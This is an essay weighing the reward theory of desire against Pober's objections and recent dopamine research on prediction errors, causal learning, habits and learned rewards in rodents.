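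The argument depends mostly on the claim that a standing desire must belong to the same stream as its occurrent counterpart. Pober supports this claim by comparing a desire to a light bulb. The occurrent desire is the bulb when it is lit, so it cannot be part of a different lamp. This is convincing if an occurrent desire is, by definition, a standing desire in its active state. But then Arpaly and Schroeder can deny that occurrent desires in this sense are what move people to act. A pollen allergy makes people sneeze, but it is a standing state of the immune system, not of the nose. What moves people might likewise be an effect of their desires. Juice is rewarding to a monkey whether or not a light comes first, and because of this the monkey's reward system comes to expect a reward when the light appears. This expectation makes the monkey reach for the lever. Arpaly and Schroeder can say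 that the desire is what makes the juice rewarding, and that the expectation is only an effect of the desire, which in Homer's case has outlasted it.

If a desire is active only when the reward is received, as this reply holds, then Marta's desire to be with her sister is inactive on Friday evening while she packs, and becomes active when her sister opens the door. That is almost the reverse of what philosophers mean by an occurrent desire. Pober complains that Arpaly and Schroeder recognize the state that moves people but refuse to call it a desire. His argument shows that their theory lacks a good account of occurrent desires, but it shows that they are wrong about standing desires only if we accept that both kinds must belong to the same stream.

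### Can a desire be a prediction?

Arpaly and Schroeder considered and rejected expected reward (2014, p. 286) because an expectation is a prediction, which is true or false, whereas a desire is neither. Homer's reward system made a false prediction about the bar, but it would be odd to call his craving false. Received reward avoids this difficulty because the amount of reward the creature gets is whatever the received reward stream registers, so the stream cannot be mistaken.

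The objection relies on the idea of direction of fit, which philosophers often explain with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a list, while a detective follows him and notes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the shopper's list includes butter and there is none in his basket, he should go back for it, whereas if the detective has written "butter" by mistake, he should cross it out. Beliefs, like the detective's list, should fit the world, while the world should change to fit desires, as the basket should change to fit the shopping list.

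Pober's answer comes from Nanay's *Mental Imagery* (2023). Nanay thinks that talk of direction of fit treats two questions as one. The first is whether a state describes or prescribes its object. The second is how people use the state, and in particular what they change when it doesn't match the world. Nanay argues that people represent the goals of their desires in mental imagery, and that imagery describes things just as perception does. A person who pictures himself drinking a glass of milk has only a description of that situation in mind, but he can use it differently from someone who has a belief.

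In Pober's example, he both believes and desires that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. Both states have the same content, which is true if the sun shines. If he wakes up to grey skies, he should give up the belief. He has no reason to give up the desire, and because of it he should use a machine that controlled the weather if he had one. Pober concludes that a desire can have the content of a prediction, as long as people don't treat it as they treat a predictive belief. He adds that Schroeder derives the contents of beliefs and desires from the same representational capacities. Nanay also sees no obvious reason why a state that drives reward-based learning, as desires do in Schroeder's theory, must prescribe anything.

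This answers the general objection, but expected reward is an awkward example of a state that people don't use as a belief. When the bar disappoints Homer, his reward system lowers its expectation, much as the detective corrects his list, and the purpose of a prediction error is to make such corrections. The expectation also moves Homer to get a bar, as a desire would, so it seems to be used as both a belief and a desire. Nanay discusses states with both directions of fit, which Ruth Millikan called pushmi-pullyu representations. For example, someone who shouts "Dinner!" both reports that the food is ready and tells people to come and eat it.

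Another difficulty is that the two uses involve different contents. Homer's reward system corrects its estimate of *how rewarding the bar is*, while Homer tries to make it true that *he eats one*. The Boston example has only one content, that it will be sunny, so it does not show how a prediction about reward could also be a desire for a candy bar. Pober could say that the desire is for the bar and includes an estimate of its reward. That would bring him close to Carruthers, who thinks desires can be correct or incorrect about the value of their objects. It would also fit Homer's case, since he did get something wrong, but Pober would have to give up Arpaly and Schroeder's view that desires are neither correct nor incorrect about the world.

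The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will* (2019) includes a proposal to replace the everyday concept of desire with both reward and value, so that we no longer have to ask which of the two is the desire. We would say only that the candy bar had a high value for Homer and no reward. Arpaly and Schroeder can't give up the concept of desire, because their theory of blame depends on how strong a person's desires are.

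### Addiction and blame

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *In Praise of Desire* repeats the book's example of two parents who each leave their infant children in a freezing car overnight, one to take cocaine and the other to watch a football match. Most people would condemn both but would probably think a little worse of the football fan. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that people deserve praise or blame for an action according to the intrinsic desires behind it, or the lack of them. A parent who puts cocaine before his children would seem to want it more than their safety, so it is hard to see why he should have any excuse.

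They answer that the addict does not want the drug as much as his behaviour suggests. In their view, addiction affects expected reward, which adds to his motivation but not to his desire. Noggle (2016), in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation*, explains how Schroeder thinks this happens. Ordinary rewards strengthen motivation less and less as they are repeated, but addictive drugs bypass this limit by releasing dopamine directly.

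Suppose that a dose brings a reward of 1, and that the drug's chemical effect guarantees a learning signal of at least 0.4, however much the user expects. With a learning rate of 0.5, an expectation that starts at 1 rises by 0.2 with every dose. After ten doses it is 3, although a dose still brings only 1. Suppose also that the football fan both expects and receives 3 from a match, and that the user and the fan each desire their children's safety with a strength of 2. Both leave their children in the car, because the reward each expects is greater than 2.

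| | Motivation | Strength of desire, original theory | Strength of desire, revised theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addict, for the drug | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fan, for the match | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On the original theory, the addict wants his children to be safe more than he wants the drug, but an inflated expectation of reward makes him act against that preference. On the revised theory, his desire for the drug has itself grown as strong as the fan's desire for football. Pober concludes that Arpaly and Schroeder's excuse for the addict fails, though he thinks there are probably other excuses.

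The theories differ in this case only if the drug's chemical effect does not count as received reward. If it did count, the original theory would also imply that the desire had grown. Arpaly and Schroeder have a good reason to exclude it, because the drug raises dopamine without involving any representation.

But the excuse they give the addict seems too generous. Imagine a third parent who loved football as a boy and leaves his children in the car because his reward system expects a reward of 3 from the match. Like Homer, he gets nothing from it. On the original theory he had no desire to watch football, so he should have an even better excuse than the addict. But surely nobody would blame him less on hearing that the match had bored him. The reward he expected when he shut the car door seems to matter more than the reward he got. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that the addict's expectation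 is harder to correct than this man's, but then the excuse would depend on that difficulty and not on how little the addict desires the drug.

The reviewer also doubts Arpaly and Schroeder's claim that addictive behaviour is partly due to habit. People can usually stop a tic once they notice it, but noticing an addiction does not end it. Cruelty also does not become more excusable when it becomes a habit. The reviewer thinks, and Pober would agree, that strong desires draw more and more attention when they are unsatisfied, so a powerful craving is evidence of a powerful desire.

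A strong desire might even excuse the addict. The reviewer suggests that the addict's desire is strong enough to overwhelm his self-control. The football fan's desire cannot have been that strong, so he must have lacked self-control. But the addict's desire cannot be so strong that nobody could resist it. Noggle cites studies of addicted pilots and physicians who would lose their jobs if they failed a drug test, in which 80 to 90 per cent stayed off drugs. Pickard, in *Craving for drugs*, also argues that craving is not irresistible. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, point out that people who cannot control their dopamine system may still be able to control how it affects what they do.

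Noggle is more interested in the 10 to 20 per cent who took drugs anyway. He thinks the persistence of their motivation sets these addicts apart. A man about to look into a petrol tank by the light of a match loses all inclination to do so as soon as he realizes what he is doing. An addict may know just as well that a dose would be disastrous, but the urge persists and he has to keep resisting it. According to *Addiction and Self-Control*, a Metapsychology review of a collection on the subject, Gideon Yaffe argues that we can resent addicts for hurting people and still treat them more sympathetically, because addiction makes their lives harder. These excuses are compatible with either theory of desire.

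The dispute also depends on the assumption that drugs inflate expected reward. Pober takes his evidence from Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, but he admits that he is translating it, because Berridge and Robinson do not think that the relevant brain structures compute expected and received reward. They think that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for wanting more sensitive while the pleasure declines. Noggle quotes Richard Holton, who contrasts addictive drugs with a clever device for peeling garlic. Someone who finds that the device doesn't work stops wanting it, but an addict can go on wanting a drug while judging it to be bad.

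If Berridge and Robinson are right, an addict's reward system might correctly expect a reward of 1 from the drug while he feels a motivation of 3. The revised theory would then give his desire a strength of 1, as the original theory does, and Arpaly and Schroeder's excuse would be available again. The Blog of the APA's *Reconciling and Manifest and Scientific Images of Addiction* (2025) describes what a cue triggers in an addict as simply a motivation to take drugs, and argues that philosophers who have called it a desire should reconsider. Gibson (2024), in *The Science and Moral Psychology of Addiction*, prefers to call such states "hybrid intentions".

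## Whether the brain has a learning signal of the required kind

Schroeder, Arpaly and Pober all identify human desires with states of one reward system in the brain, so findings about that system could count against their theories. Pober acknowledges that neuroscientists have questioned whether the dopamine system computes reward, and he leaves the neural side of his theory open until they settle this. But he says that, to his knowledge, nobody has challenged the idea that the brain processes and predicts reward values.

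### What the theory requires

The reward theory of desire needs a signal that many different representations can influence, including the perception of a smile, the thought that a law has changed, and the tracking of blood sugar in a hungry child. The signal must drive a kind of learning in which a good outcome strengthens the connections that led to it. The brain must also treat received reward differently from expected reward, to separate what a creature wants from what merely predicts it.

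The signal need not be dopamine, and the formula for the prediction error need not be exactly right. In a footnote that Pober quotes, Arpaly and Schroeder require only that scientists find a natural kind useful for explaining, predicting and controlling psychological phenomena.

If dopamine signals prediction errors, the learning has a known mechanism. The review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* explains that an unexpected reward releases dopamine in the striatum, where it strengthens inputs that were active just before. In this way, a smile could make Juan more likely to repeat his step.

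There is also some evidence that the signal depends on more than simple sensations. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine release in rats during a task called sensory preconditioning. A rat first learns that one neutral cue follows another, such as a light after a tone. It then learns that the light means food, and finally hears the tone again. Food has never directly followed the tone, so the rat has to infer the tone's value. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reflected this inferred value. This inference is much simpler than Khan's thought about the death penalty, but the result shows that the signal can depend on what an animal has worked out.

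The same experiment also creates a difficulty, because dopamine release already tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues before any food was involved. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, likewise found that new, neutral cues triggered dopamine release in mice, and that this response faded to baseline as the cues became familiar. So a representation can contribute to a dopamine signal even when the animal has no apparent interest in the thing represented.

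### Whether dopamine teaches or attracts

According to Berridge's incentive salience theory, dopamine makes a reward or its cue attractive at that moment. If that is all dopamine does, it is not the learning signal the reward theory requires, and the theory needs a different one elsewhere in the brain.

Researchers can test this by stimulating dopamine neurons at different moments. The neuroscientist Weixing Pan reports that stimulation at the time of a reward can be enough to make animals start and keep seeking the reward, but that stimulation in place of the cue did not make them seek it. This suggests that dopamine drives learning and that a burst of it is not enough to produce wanting. Berridge could reply that a burst has to make something attractive, and that without a cue there was nothing for it to make attractive.

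*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment that partly answers this reply. The experimenters stimulated animals' dopamine neurons while a cue was present. The animals licked a lot in anticipation only if the cue normally came before a reward. So even when a cue was present, dopamine did not create a new attraction, though it might amplify one the animal had already learned.

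Hennig and colleagues nevertheless think that dopamine affects behaviour immediately as well as driving learning. In their preprint they reanalysed recordings from 14 mice that had learned to expect water after an odour. On the last day of training, when there was little left to learn, the mice still licked more on trials with a larger dopamine response to the odour (the average correlation was 0.33). The mice might have smelled the odour more clearly on some trials, which could have raised both dopamine and licking without dopamine directly affecting licking. Hennig and colleagues therefore also looked at the intervals between trials, when there was no odour. Spontaneous peaks in dopamine came just before increases in licking, which is hard to explain by a clearer smell. However, this did not happen reliably in every phase of the experiment, so something else seems to control whether dopamine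 affects licking.

A signal that both drives learning and makes things attractive would fit Schroeder's main argument, which requires a single system behind learning and action. But it would not show which of these two roles is essential to desire.

### Predicting rewards or looking for their causes

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, accept that dopamine helps animals learn but deny that it signals reward prediction errors. On their account, a mouse that gets something important, such as a drop of sugar water, looks back through its memory for what came before. Suppose that in an hour it hears 30 tones and gets 10 drops, and that 9 of the drops follow a tone. Looking back from a drop, the probability that a tone came first is 0.9. Bayes' rule converts this into a prediction:

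p(drop | tone) = p(tone | drop) × p(drop) / p(tone) = 0.9 × 10/30 = 0.3

The answer is correct, since 9 of the 30 tones led to a drop. On this view, dopamine signals an event whose causes the animal should learn. Sugar is such an event from the start, and the tone becomes one once the mouse learns that the tone leads to sugar.

The causal account can explain many of the classic findings, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the two accounts predict different results. In the simplest, they gave drops of sugar water to mice that had never been in an experiment. The drops came at random, about every 12 seconds on average. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the first drop should cause the largest response. If a drop is worth 1 and the mouse expects nothing, the error is 1. Once the mouse has learned that drops are common in this place and expects, say,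 0.1 at any moment, the error falls to 0.9. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so the response did not grow simply because they were slow to discover that they liked sugar.

Another experiment tested whether value passes from a reward to earlier cues through a chain of predictions. The experimenters trained mice on a sequence of one cue, a second cue and then sugar, and suppressed their dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar arrived. On the standard account, this should have prevented the mice from learning about the first cue, but every mouse learned the task and developed a dopamine response to that cue.

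Jeong and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out every version of the standard account, because theorists can make different assumptions about how an animal divides time into states. They also measured dopamine in only one region, though they chose it because the evidence for prediction errors was strongest there.

The main reply came from Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They first taught two groups of mice that an odour meant water. One group then got extra water without warning, while the other got extra water only after a second odour. In both groups, water still followed the first odour as often as before. Licking and dopamine responses to that odour fell in the group that got unannounced water and stayed the same in the other group.

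The formula for the prediction error can explain this. Suppose the first odour has a value of 0.8. If the time between odours has a value of 0, the error when the first odour appears is 0.8. If water delivered without an odour raises the value of that time to 0.3, the error falls to 0.5. When a second odour precedes the extra water, a mouse that smells nothing can tell that no water is about to arrive. The value of the time between odours then stays low and the error stays close to 0.8, provided that the mouse gives little weight to more distant rewards.

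The causal account seems to make the wrong prediction here. If half the water is extra, the first odour precedes a given reward with probability 0.5 in both groups, so the account predicts that the response will weaken in both. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary in the same issue of the journal, concluded that the results reaffirmed the prediction error account. However, *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng and Jeong, 2024) had found that a causal model fitted rats' dopamine responses better in a similar experiment.

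*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* defends the causal account by suggesting that Qian's mice came to treat the two odours as alike because both led to water. If so, every reward the second group received would still have followed "an odour", which would have protected what they had learned. This is possible, but it needs independent support. For example, if the mice did treat the odours as alike, teaching them that one no longer led to water should also have weakened their response to the other.

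Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) reported stronger evidence for the causal account in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They played thirsty mice a tone and then gave them sugar water. Mice that waited about one minute between trials needed an average of 94 trials to learn, while mice that waited about ten minutes needed 8.8. The total training time was about the same, so about nine in ten of the more frequent trials had in effect made no difference.

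Standard models do not explain why the learning rate should increase tenfold when rewards are ten times rarer. In the causal model, a mouse updates its memory of what came before a reward only when it gets a reward. If rewards are ten times rarer, each one must count ten times as much for the memory to cover the same stretch of the past. Burke and colleagues also tested a consequence of this by giving sugar after only half of the tones. The mice then needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as when every tone led to sugar.

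With an hour between trials, the rule predicted that mice would learn in 1.3 trials, but they took 3.6. A standard model came much closer to the results when Burke and colleagues adjusted its learning rate for the time between rewards, though they considered this adjustment ad hoc. Jeong was one of Burke's co-authors, so a replication by critics of the causal account would be more persuasive. As of early 2026, neither account could easily explain all the experiments.

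The reward theory could still be true if the causal account is right, because dopamine would still drive learning. In Jeong's model, the dopamine response to sugar levels off at a height that depends on the sugar's incentive value, so the model still includes something that functions as reward. But Schroeder excludes predictive cues because their reward signals depend on a continued association with other things, and he would need to change this test. When Jeong and colleagues stopped giving sugar after a tone, the mice stopped licking in anticipation, but their dopamine response to the tone remained well above zero. The tone might therefore pass Schroeder's test, although the mice presumably did not want to hear it for its own sake. He could exclude it by requiring that a representation's reward signal not depend even on the memory of an association.

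Aversion is another problem. Jeong and colleagues say that an animal should learn the causes of punishments as well as rewards, and Burke and colleagues found that longer intervals between shocks sped up learning, much as longer intervals between rewards do. If dopamine only marked events as worth explaining, something else would have to determine whether the animal wanted or dreaded them.

### A signal for repeating actions

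Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, argue that there are at least two dopamine signals, whereas the dispute so far has been about what a single one does. They trained mice to go to one port for water when they heard mostly low tones and to another when they heard mostly high ones. Dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, behaved much like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, towards the back of the brain, dopamine hardly responded to water but rose when the mouse moved to one side.

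Greenstreet and colleagues propose that the tail of the striatum receives an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action. Suppose a low tone sounds and an untrained mouse is equally likely to turn left or right. If it turns left, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. After long practice, it might predict the left turn with probability 0.9, and the error would be only 0.1. The error does not depend on whether the mouse gets water.

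The recordings fitted this proposal. The response to the movement shrank as the mice learned, and it did not change when they got more or less water than expected. When the experimenters replaced a familiar tone with white noise, the response to the same movement grew, because the noise did not predict the movement. In the ventral striatum, by contrast, the response to the noise was smaller than the response to the tone, as expected if the noise did not predict water.

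To test whether the signal drives learning, Greenstreet and colleagues released dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain as mice left the central port in response to certain sounds. Over the session, the mice increasingly chose the side opposite the stimulation. The stimulation did not bias their choice on the trial in which it was given, so it seems to have strengthened the link between sound and movement. It had no effect when given after the mice had reached the water port, and the mice neither sought nor avoided places where they received it.

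This signal would not be much use by itself. A simulated mouse that learned only from action prediction errors kept choosing at random, because it repeated left and right turns equally often. When Greenstreet and colleagues added a reward prediction error, the simulated mouse first learned which turns led to water, and the action signal then helped make those turns routine. Real mice that had lost the dopamine neurons supplying the tail of the striatum learned more slowly than other mice and never performed as well.

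These results support Schroeder's distinction between desires and habits. The woman who turns towards the office on her day off may have learned to do so partly from a signal of this kind, without any desire to go there.

### Which signals could produce desires

The results also show that the definition of desire is incomplete. A mouse's representation of itself as turning left may contribute to the action prediction error, which strengthens the connection between a sound and turning left. If any learning signal of this sort could produce a desire, the mouse would intrinsically desire to turn left and to make nearly every other movement it made.

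One reply is that the signal may come from a command to move, which is neither a perception nor a thought. Greenstreet and colleagues leave open whether the preparation or the execution of a movement drives the signal. But this reply would make the theory depend on a detail of the brain's wiring. Even if the mouse's perception of its own turn fed the same signal, the mouse would not seem to want the turn for its own sake.

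A better solution is to restrict the kind of learning. The theory could require that representing P make the creature more likely to do whatever leads to P. A reward signal meets this requirement, because water strengthens the turn that led to it. The action signal strengthens the turn itself, but there is no sign that it makes a mouse seek opportunities to turn. The requirement also excludes the neutral light in the rat experiment, since learning that a light follows a tone does not make a rat try to switch on the light.

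The disadvantage is that this requirement brings the theory closer to an action theory. It would deny desires to Strawson's Weather Watchers, who cannot act. Learning to forecast sunshine would not be enough to give them a desire, because dopamine also seems to help rats learn to predict things they don't care about.

The alternative is to restrict what the signal responds to, for example by requiring that equally unexpected outcomes can produce different signals depending on how rewarding they are. The action prediction error fails this test because it depends only on how strongly the animal predicted its movement. A Weather Watcher could pass if unexpected sunshine produced a positive signal and an equally unexpected storm a negative one. However, a loud noise may also produce a larger signal than a quiet one without being more rewarding. The theory would therefore need to distinguish reward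 from intensity, perhaps by the sign of the signal.

In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (2022), Seitz, Hoang and colleagues gave animals a reward and then a cue, so the cue did not predict that reward. The animals still learned to associate the two, but not when the experimenters inhibited dopamine neurons during the transition from reward to cue. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal rather than a value signal. If so, reward may be only one of several things that affect the signal, and a reward theory of desire would have to identify the part due to reward.

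### One kind or several

The research could turn out in three ways for the reward theory. First, the functional definition could survive with different biology from the one Schroeder described. The best evidence for this would be further support for the causal account, and evidence that some outcomes count as more rewarding than others and that this difference determines what animals learn to pursue. Burke and colleagues found a hint that such a system also tracks different rewards separately. Mice given extra chocolate milk between trials still learned to associate the tone with the sugar water in 12 trials, when they should have needed about 27 if all rewards had counted alike.

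Alternatively, the theory may have to specify one learning signal among several. Greenstreet's results favour this possibility, especially if the signals come from separate groups of neurons. The tail of the striatum may have two such signals. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw responses to threats there, and they suggest that genetically distinct neurons may carry the threat and movement signals. The reward signal, by contrast, seems to be widespread. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* describes similar dips in dopamine in every part of the striatum it covers, including one where an earlier study had found none. Responses to cues differed more between parts.

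Schroeder would least like to find that "desire" covers more than one kind. It would if animals learned how to get rewards through one signal and were attracted to rewards through another, or if food and company trained separate systems that had little in common. According to Pober, Paul Griffiths, who developed this approach for emotions, concluded that scientists should stop using a psychological term if it turns out to refer to two kinds, as "jade" does. Arpaly and Schroeder could instead keep "desire" for the system that learns, but they would then have to explain why the term fits that system better than the one that makes rewards attractive.

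The dopamine evidence currently favours a theory that names one of several signals. Hennig's results suggest that attraction and learning share a signal, while Greenstreet's suggest that habits have their own. But the separate mechanisms for wanting and liking still point to more than one kind of signal. Nearly all of these experiments involve thirsty or hungry rodents working for drink or food, so they provide little evidence about whether the same signal underlies a person's desire for a friend's company or a change in the law.

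## Innate and learned rewards

Nobody is born with a desire like Khan's for the abolition of the death penalty. For the reward theory to explain her desire, experience must have changed her reward system so that it responds to thoughts about laws. Schroeder thinks this kind of change is common. According to Leonard Katz's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder holds that the dopamine signal produces new standing desires as well as habits.

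Experience can also make a creature seek something it does not want for its own sake. Suppose a light comes on in a rat's cage shortly before sugar water arrives. The sugar water is an innate reward, since rats do not have to learn to like sweet things. The light might become a predictive cue, which the rat would work to turn on only because it expects sugar to follow. Or it might become a learned reward, which the rat would work for even if it expected nothing else. Money can be either. Most people want banknotes for what they will buy, but a miser may want them for their own sake.

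### Spoiling the sugar

*The amygdala* defines the standard test of whether an animal will work for a cue. The animal first learns that a tone predicts food. It then gets two levers, neither of which delivers food. One produces the tone and the other does nothing. If the animal learns to press the lever that produces the tone, psychologists call the tone a conditioned reinforcer.

An animal may press a lever to hear a tone that was paired with food either because the tone has become a learned reward or because the animal hopes food will follow. An experimenter can test this by making the food unappealing before the levers appear. If the animal valued the tone only as a cue that predicts food, it should lose interest in the tone.

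Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005) reported such a test in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus*. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes the procedure. Rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick and puts them off whatever they have just drunk. Finally, the rats could press a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. They pressed it even though they no longer wanted the sugar water.

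Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, ran a similar experiment on 11 rats. A cue came before three flavoured sugar pellets. One group was then injected with lithium chloride straight after eating the pellets, until they refused to eat any more. The others had the same injections, but on different days from the pellets. For the test, the experimenters removed the food cup and gave each rat a lever and a chain. One produced the cue for one second, and the other a control cue.

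Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the cue that had signalled pellets, and spoiling the pellets did not significantly change how much they worked for it. With so few animals, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop, and even the preference for the cue was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). But another 12 rats, the controls in an experiment on brain damage, showed the same result.

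The study also used the blocking effect to test the opposite case, a cue that brings a particular food to mind but has gained no general value. Rats first learned that light A meant banana pellets and light B meant grape pellets. Burke, Franz and colleagues had checked that rats like such flavours equally but can tell them apart. The researchers then played one sound, X, together with A and another sound, Y, together with B, and gave banana pellets after both pairs.

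If the pellets are worth 1 and each light already has a value of 1, the prediction error when the pellets arrive is 1 − 1 = 0 in both cases, so neither sound should gain any value. But after B and Y, the rats got banana when they expected grape. They could learn that Y means banana, even though banana was no better than the grape they expected.

| Cue | What the rats could learn about it | Did they work for it? |
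|---|---|---|
| Light A | Its value and the flavour it predicts | Yes |
| Sound X | Nothing new | Much less |
| Sound Y | Only the flavour it predicts | Yes, about as much as for A |

Only five rats took part, but the difference between Y and X was clear (p = 0.006). In a related experiment that Burke, Franz and colleagues mention, rats stopped working for a cue like Y once its pellets were spoiled. So rats will work for a cue because it reminds them of food, but also for some cues whose food they would refuse.

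The two kinds of cue also depend on different parts of the brain. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex no longer worked for a cue like Y but still worked for an ordinary one. From the group's 2008 report of this work, Rigoli concludes that the region does not represent learned rewards. This counts against Schroeder's view that the orbitofrontal cortex classes representations as rewarding. If rats with this damage can still treat an ordinary cue as worth having, some other region must be able to class it as rewarding. The basolateral amygdala is a candidate, since rats with damage there did not work for the cue at all, though in some of them the damage extended into a neighbouring area.

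### Stored value

An animal could pass the spoiling test without having a learned reward in the technical sense. Suppose the mouse has learned to value the sound at 0.875, and an experimenter then spoils the cheese without playing the sound, so the mouse has no experience that would correct the sound's value. If it then presses a lever that plays the sound, the error is 0 + 0.875 − 0 = 0.875, and this positive error will make it press again. The mouse works for the sound without expecting cheese, but only because its estimate of the sound's value is out of date.

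Schroeder's test for whether a cue has stored value or has become a reward is to keep playing the sound without any cheese. Stored value would fade, but a learned reward would persist because the sound itself would supply some reward each time. Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers stop motivating animals after enough presentations without the original reward, which suggests that most of them have only stored value. He adds that a response that has faded in one cage often returns in another, so the value may survive, but nobody has established whether this happens when animals work for a cue.

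Rigoli considers the objection that a stored value is not part of the reward function and finds it too strict. He argues that if a reward function can be learned at all, stored values must be able to enter it. This is reasonable for his purpose of explaining what people and animals treat as an end when they choose. The rat with the spoiled sugar seems to treat the light as worth having in itself, so the light can be an end in Rigoli's sense. But it probably fails Schroeder's test for intrinsic desire.

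The same rat raises a different problem for Pober's theory, which counts the response to a cue as part of a desire for whatever the cue predicts. After the sugar water has made the rat sick, its reward system still responds to the light as if something good were coming, but the light only ever predicted sugar water. Pober could say that the rat has an outdated desire for sugar water, like Homer's for the candy bar, but then the rat would desire the sugar water while refusing to drink it.

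### How a learned reward might come about

If something as remote from food as a change in the law became rewarding by association, it would have to do so through many steps. Rigoli describes an experiment by Robert Rescorla on the first of these steps. Animals learned that a light meant food and later, with no food present, that a tone meant the light. After Rescorla made the food worthless to them, they stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. The response to the tone therefore depended less on the food's value than the response to the light did. Stored value could also explain this, since nothing had happened to correct the tone's value, but the experiment does show how something could lose its connection to the reward that gave it value.

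Learned rewards may also grow out of aversions. When one signal means an electric shock and another means no shock, animals prefer options that produce the no-shock signal, though Rigoli notes that nobody has yet tested whether they seek such safety signals for their own sake. A child who is afraid of the dark might come to love a particular lamp in the same way. Aversions may also grow out of rewards. In one experiment, pigeons preferred a stimulus that had meant food to the same stimulus combined with one that had meant no food, as if they found the no-food stimulus unpleasant. Rigoli suggests that a single rule could cover all these cases: a thing becomes rewarding if it signalled that matters were better than expected, and punishing if it signalled that they were worse.

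Khan's case needs a further explanation, because she has never encountered abolition the way she might encounter a light or a lamp. Rigoli imagines someone whose family approves when he attends religious services, wears traditional clothes and defers to his parents. After each of these has become rewarding, his brain may detect what they have in common, and from then on he finds it rewarding to respect tradition, including in new situations. Rigoli stresses that this account is speculative. Khan might have come to care about abolition in a similar way, after friends admired her for signing a petition and writing to a prisoner.

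He also points out that people acquire most of their ethical values by the end of adolescence and largely keep them. This does not establish that human values resist extinction better than a rat's interest in a light, because most people go on living among others who approve of those values, and a rat would also keep its interest in a light that was still sometimes followed by sugar. A better test would be whether someone keeps a conviction for decades among people who despise it.

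Only food, safety and the like affect survival, but Rigoli argues that evolution would produce creatures that value things like money in themselves because planning takes so much effort. A chess player cannot calculate every line to checkmate, and planning a hunter-gatherer's day was probably no simpler. If money nearly always leads to good things, it takes less effort to seek money for itself than to keep working out what it is for.

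### Wanting what others want

People may also acquire ends by watching others pursue them, without any innate reward at the time. Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning, and most of the apparent evidence for it has another explanation. In one experiment, people who read about someone trying to earn money then pursued money harder, but only if they were already interested in money. In another, people who saw a stranger choose one of two symbols became more likely to choose it. The symbols led to money, so the participants may have inferred that the stranger knew which one paid better.

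The evidence he finds most convincing comes from a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek of children aged three to five. At first, the children got a plastic disc for each correct response in a task, and their performance did not improve, so the discs apparently were not rewarding to them. The children then watched peers receive discs but could not see what the peers were doing to get them. When the children later worked for discs on another task, their performance improved.

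No disc had ever come with food, money or praise for these children, so Rigoli concludes that the discs had become ends in themselves. But children want to belong, and having what other children have may be a way of belonging, so the discs may have been a means to an innate social reward. Rigoli raises this possibility about imitation in general but not about this experiment. One could test it by letting a child earn discs alone, where no other child would ever know about them, or by showing the child that the others had lost interest in discs, which would be the equivalent of spoiling. If the child kept working for discs, that would be stronger evidence of a new desire.

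### Hunger and salt

Even an innate reward varies in value over time. A plate of pasta is more rewarding to a hungry person than to someone who has just eaten two, and the brain must somehow take this into account.

In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let some of them eat until they were full. When he gave the rats the lever again without any food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones, as Rigoli recounts. When the lever did deliver food, the full rats stopped pressing after a few trials. Until then they had eaten this food only when hungry, so they had to taste it when full to learn that it was not worth working for in that state.

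Experiments on salt by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge appear to show the opposite. The rats had never been short of salt. From time to time, a small rod came out of the cage wall with a sound and stayed for eight seconds. As it went back in, a device squirted extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats found this disgusting and learned to avoid the rod. Robinson and Berridge then injected them with chemicals that produce the feeling of severe salt deprivation. The next time the rod appeared, the rats ran to it and gnawed at it, before they had tasted salt in this new state.

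A creature that stored only a single value for the rod could not have done this. Suppose the salty water had a reward of −1 and the rod had acquired a value of −1. The injection would not change the rod's value, so a simple temporal-difference learner would keep avoiding the rod until it had tasted the salt again and found it good, just as Balleine's rats kept pressing the lever until they had tasted the food and found it disappointing.

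Steven Byrnes proposes a mechanism that could account for the salt rats in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay written mainly with artificial intelligence in mind. On his account, the brain learns how good a prospect is overall and also learns to make more specific predictions, such as how likely a plan is to lead to eating a lot or tasting salt. The hypothalamus and brainstem then score these predictions according to the body's current state. A prediction of salt counts in favour of a plan when the body is short of salt and against it when the body has plenty. The rats could therefore predict salt as before but respond differently, without any new learning.

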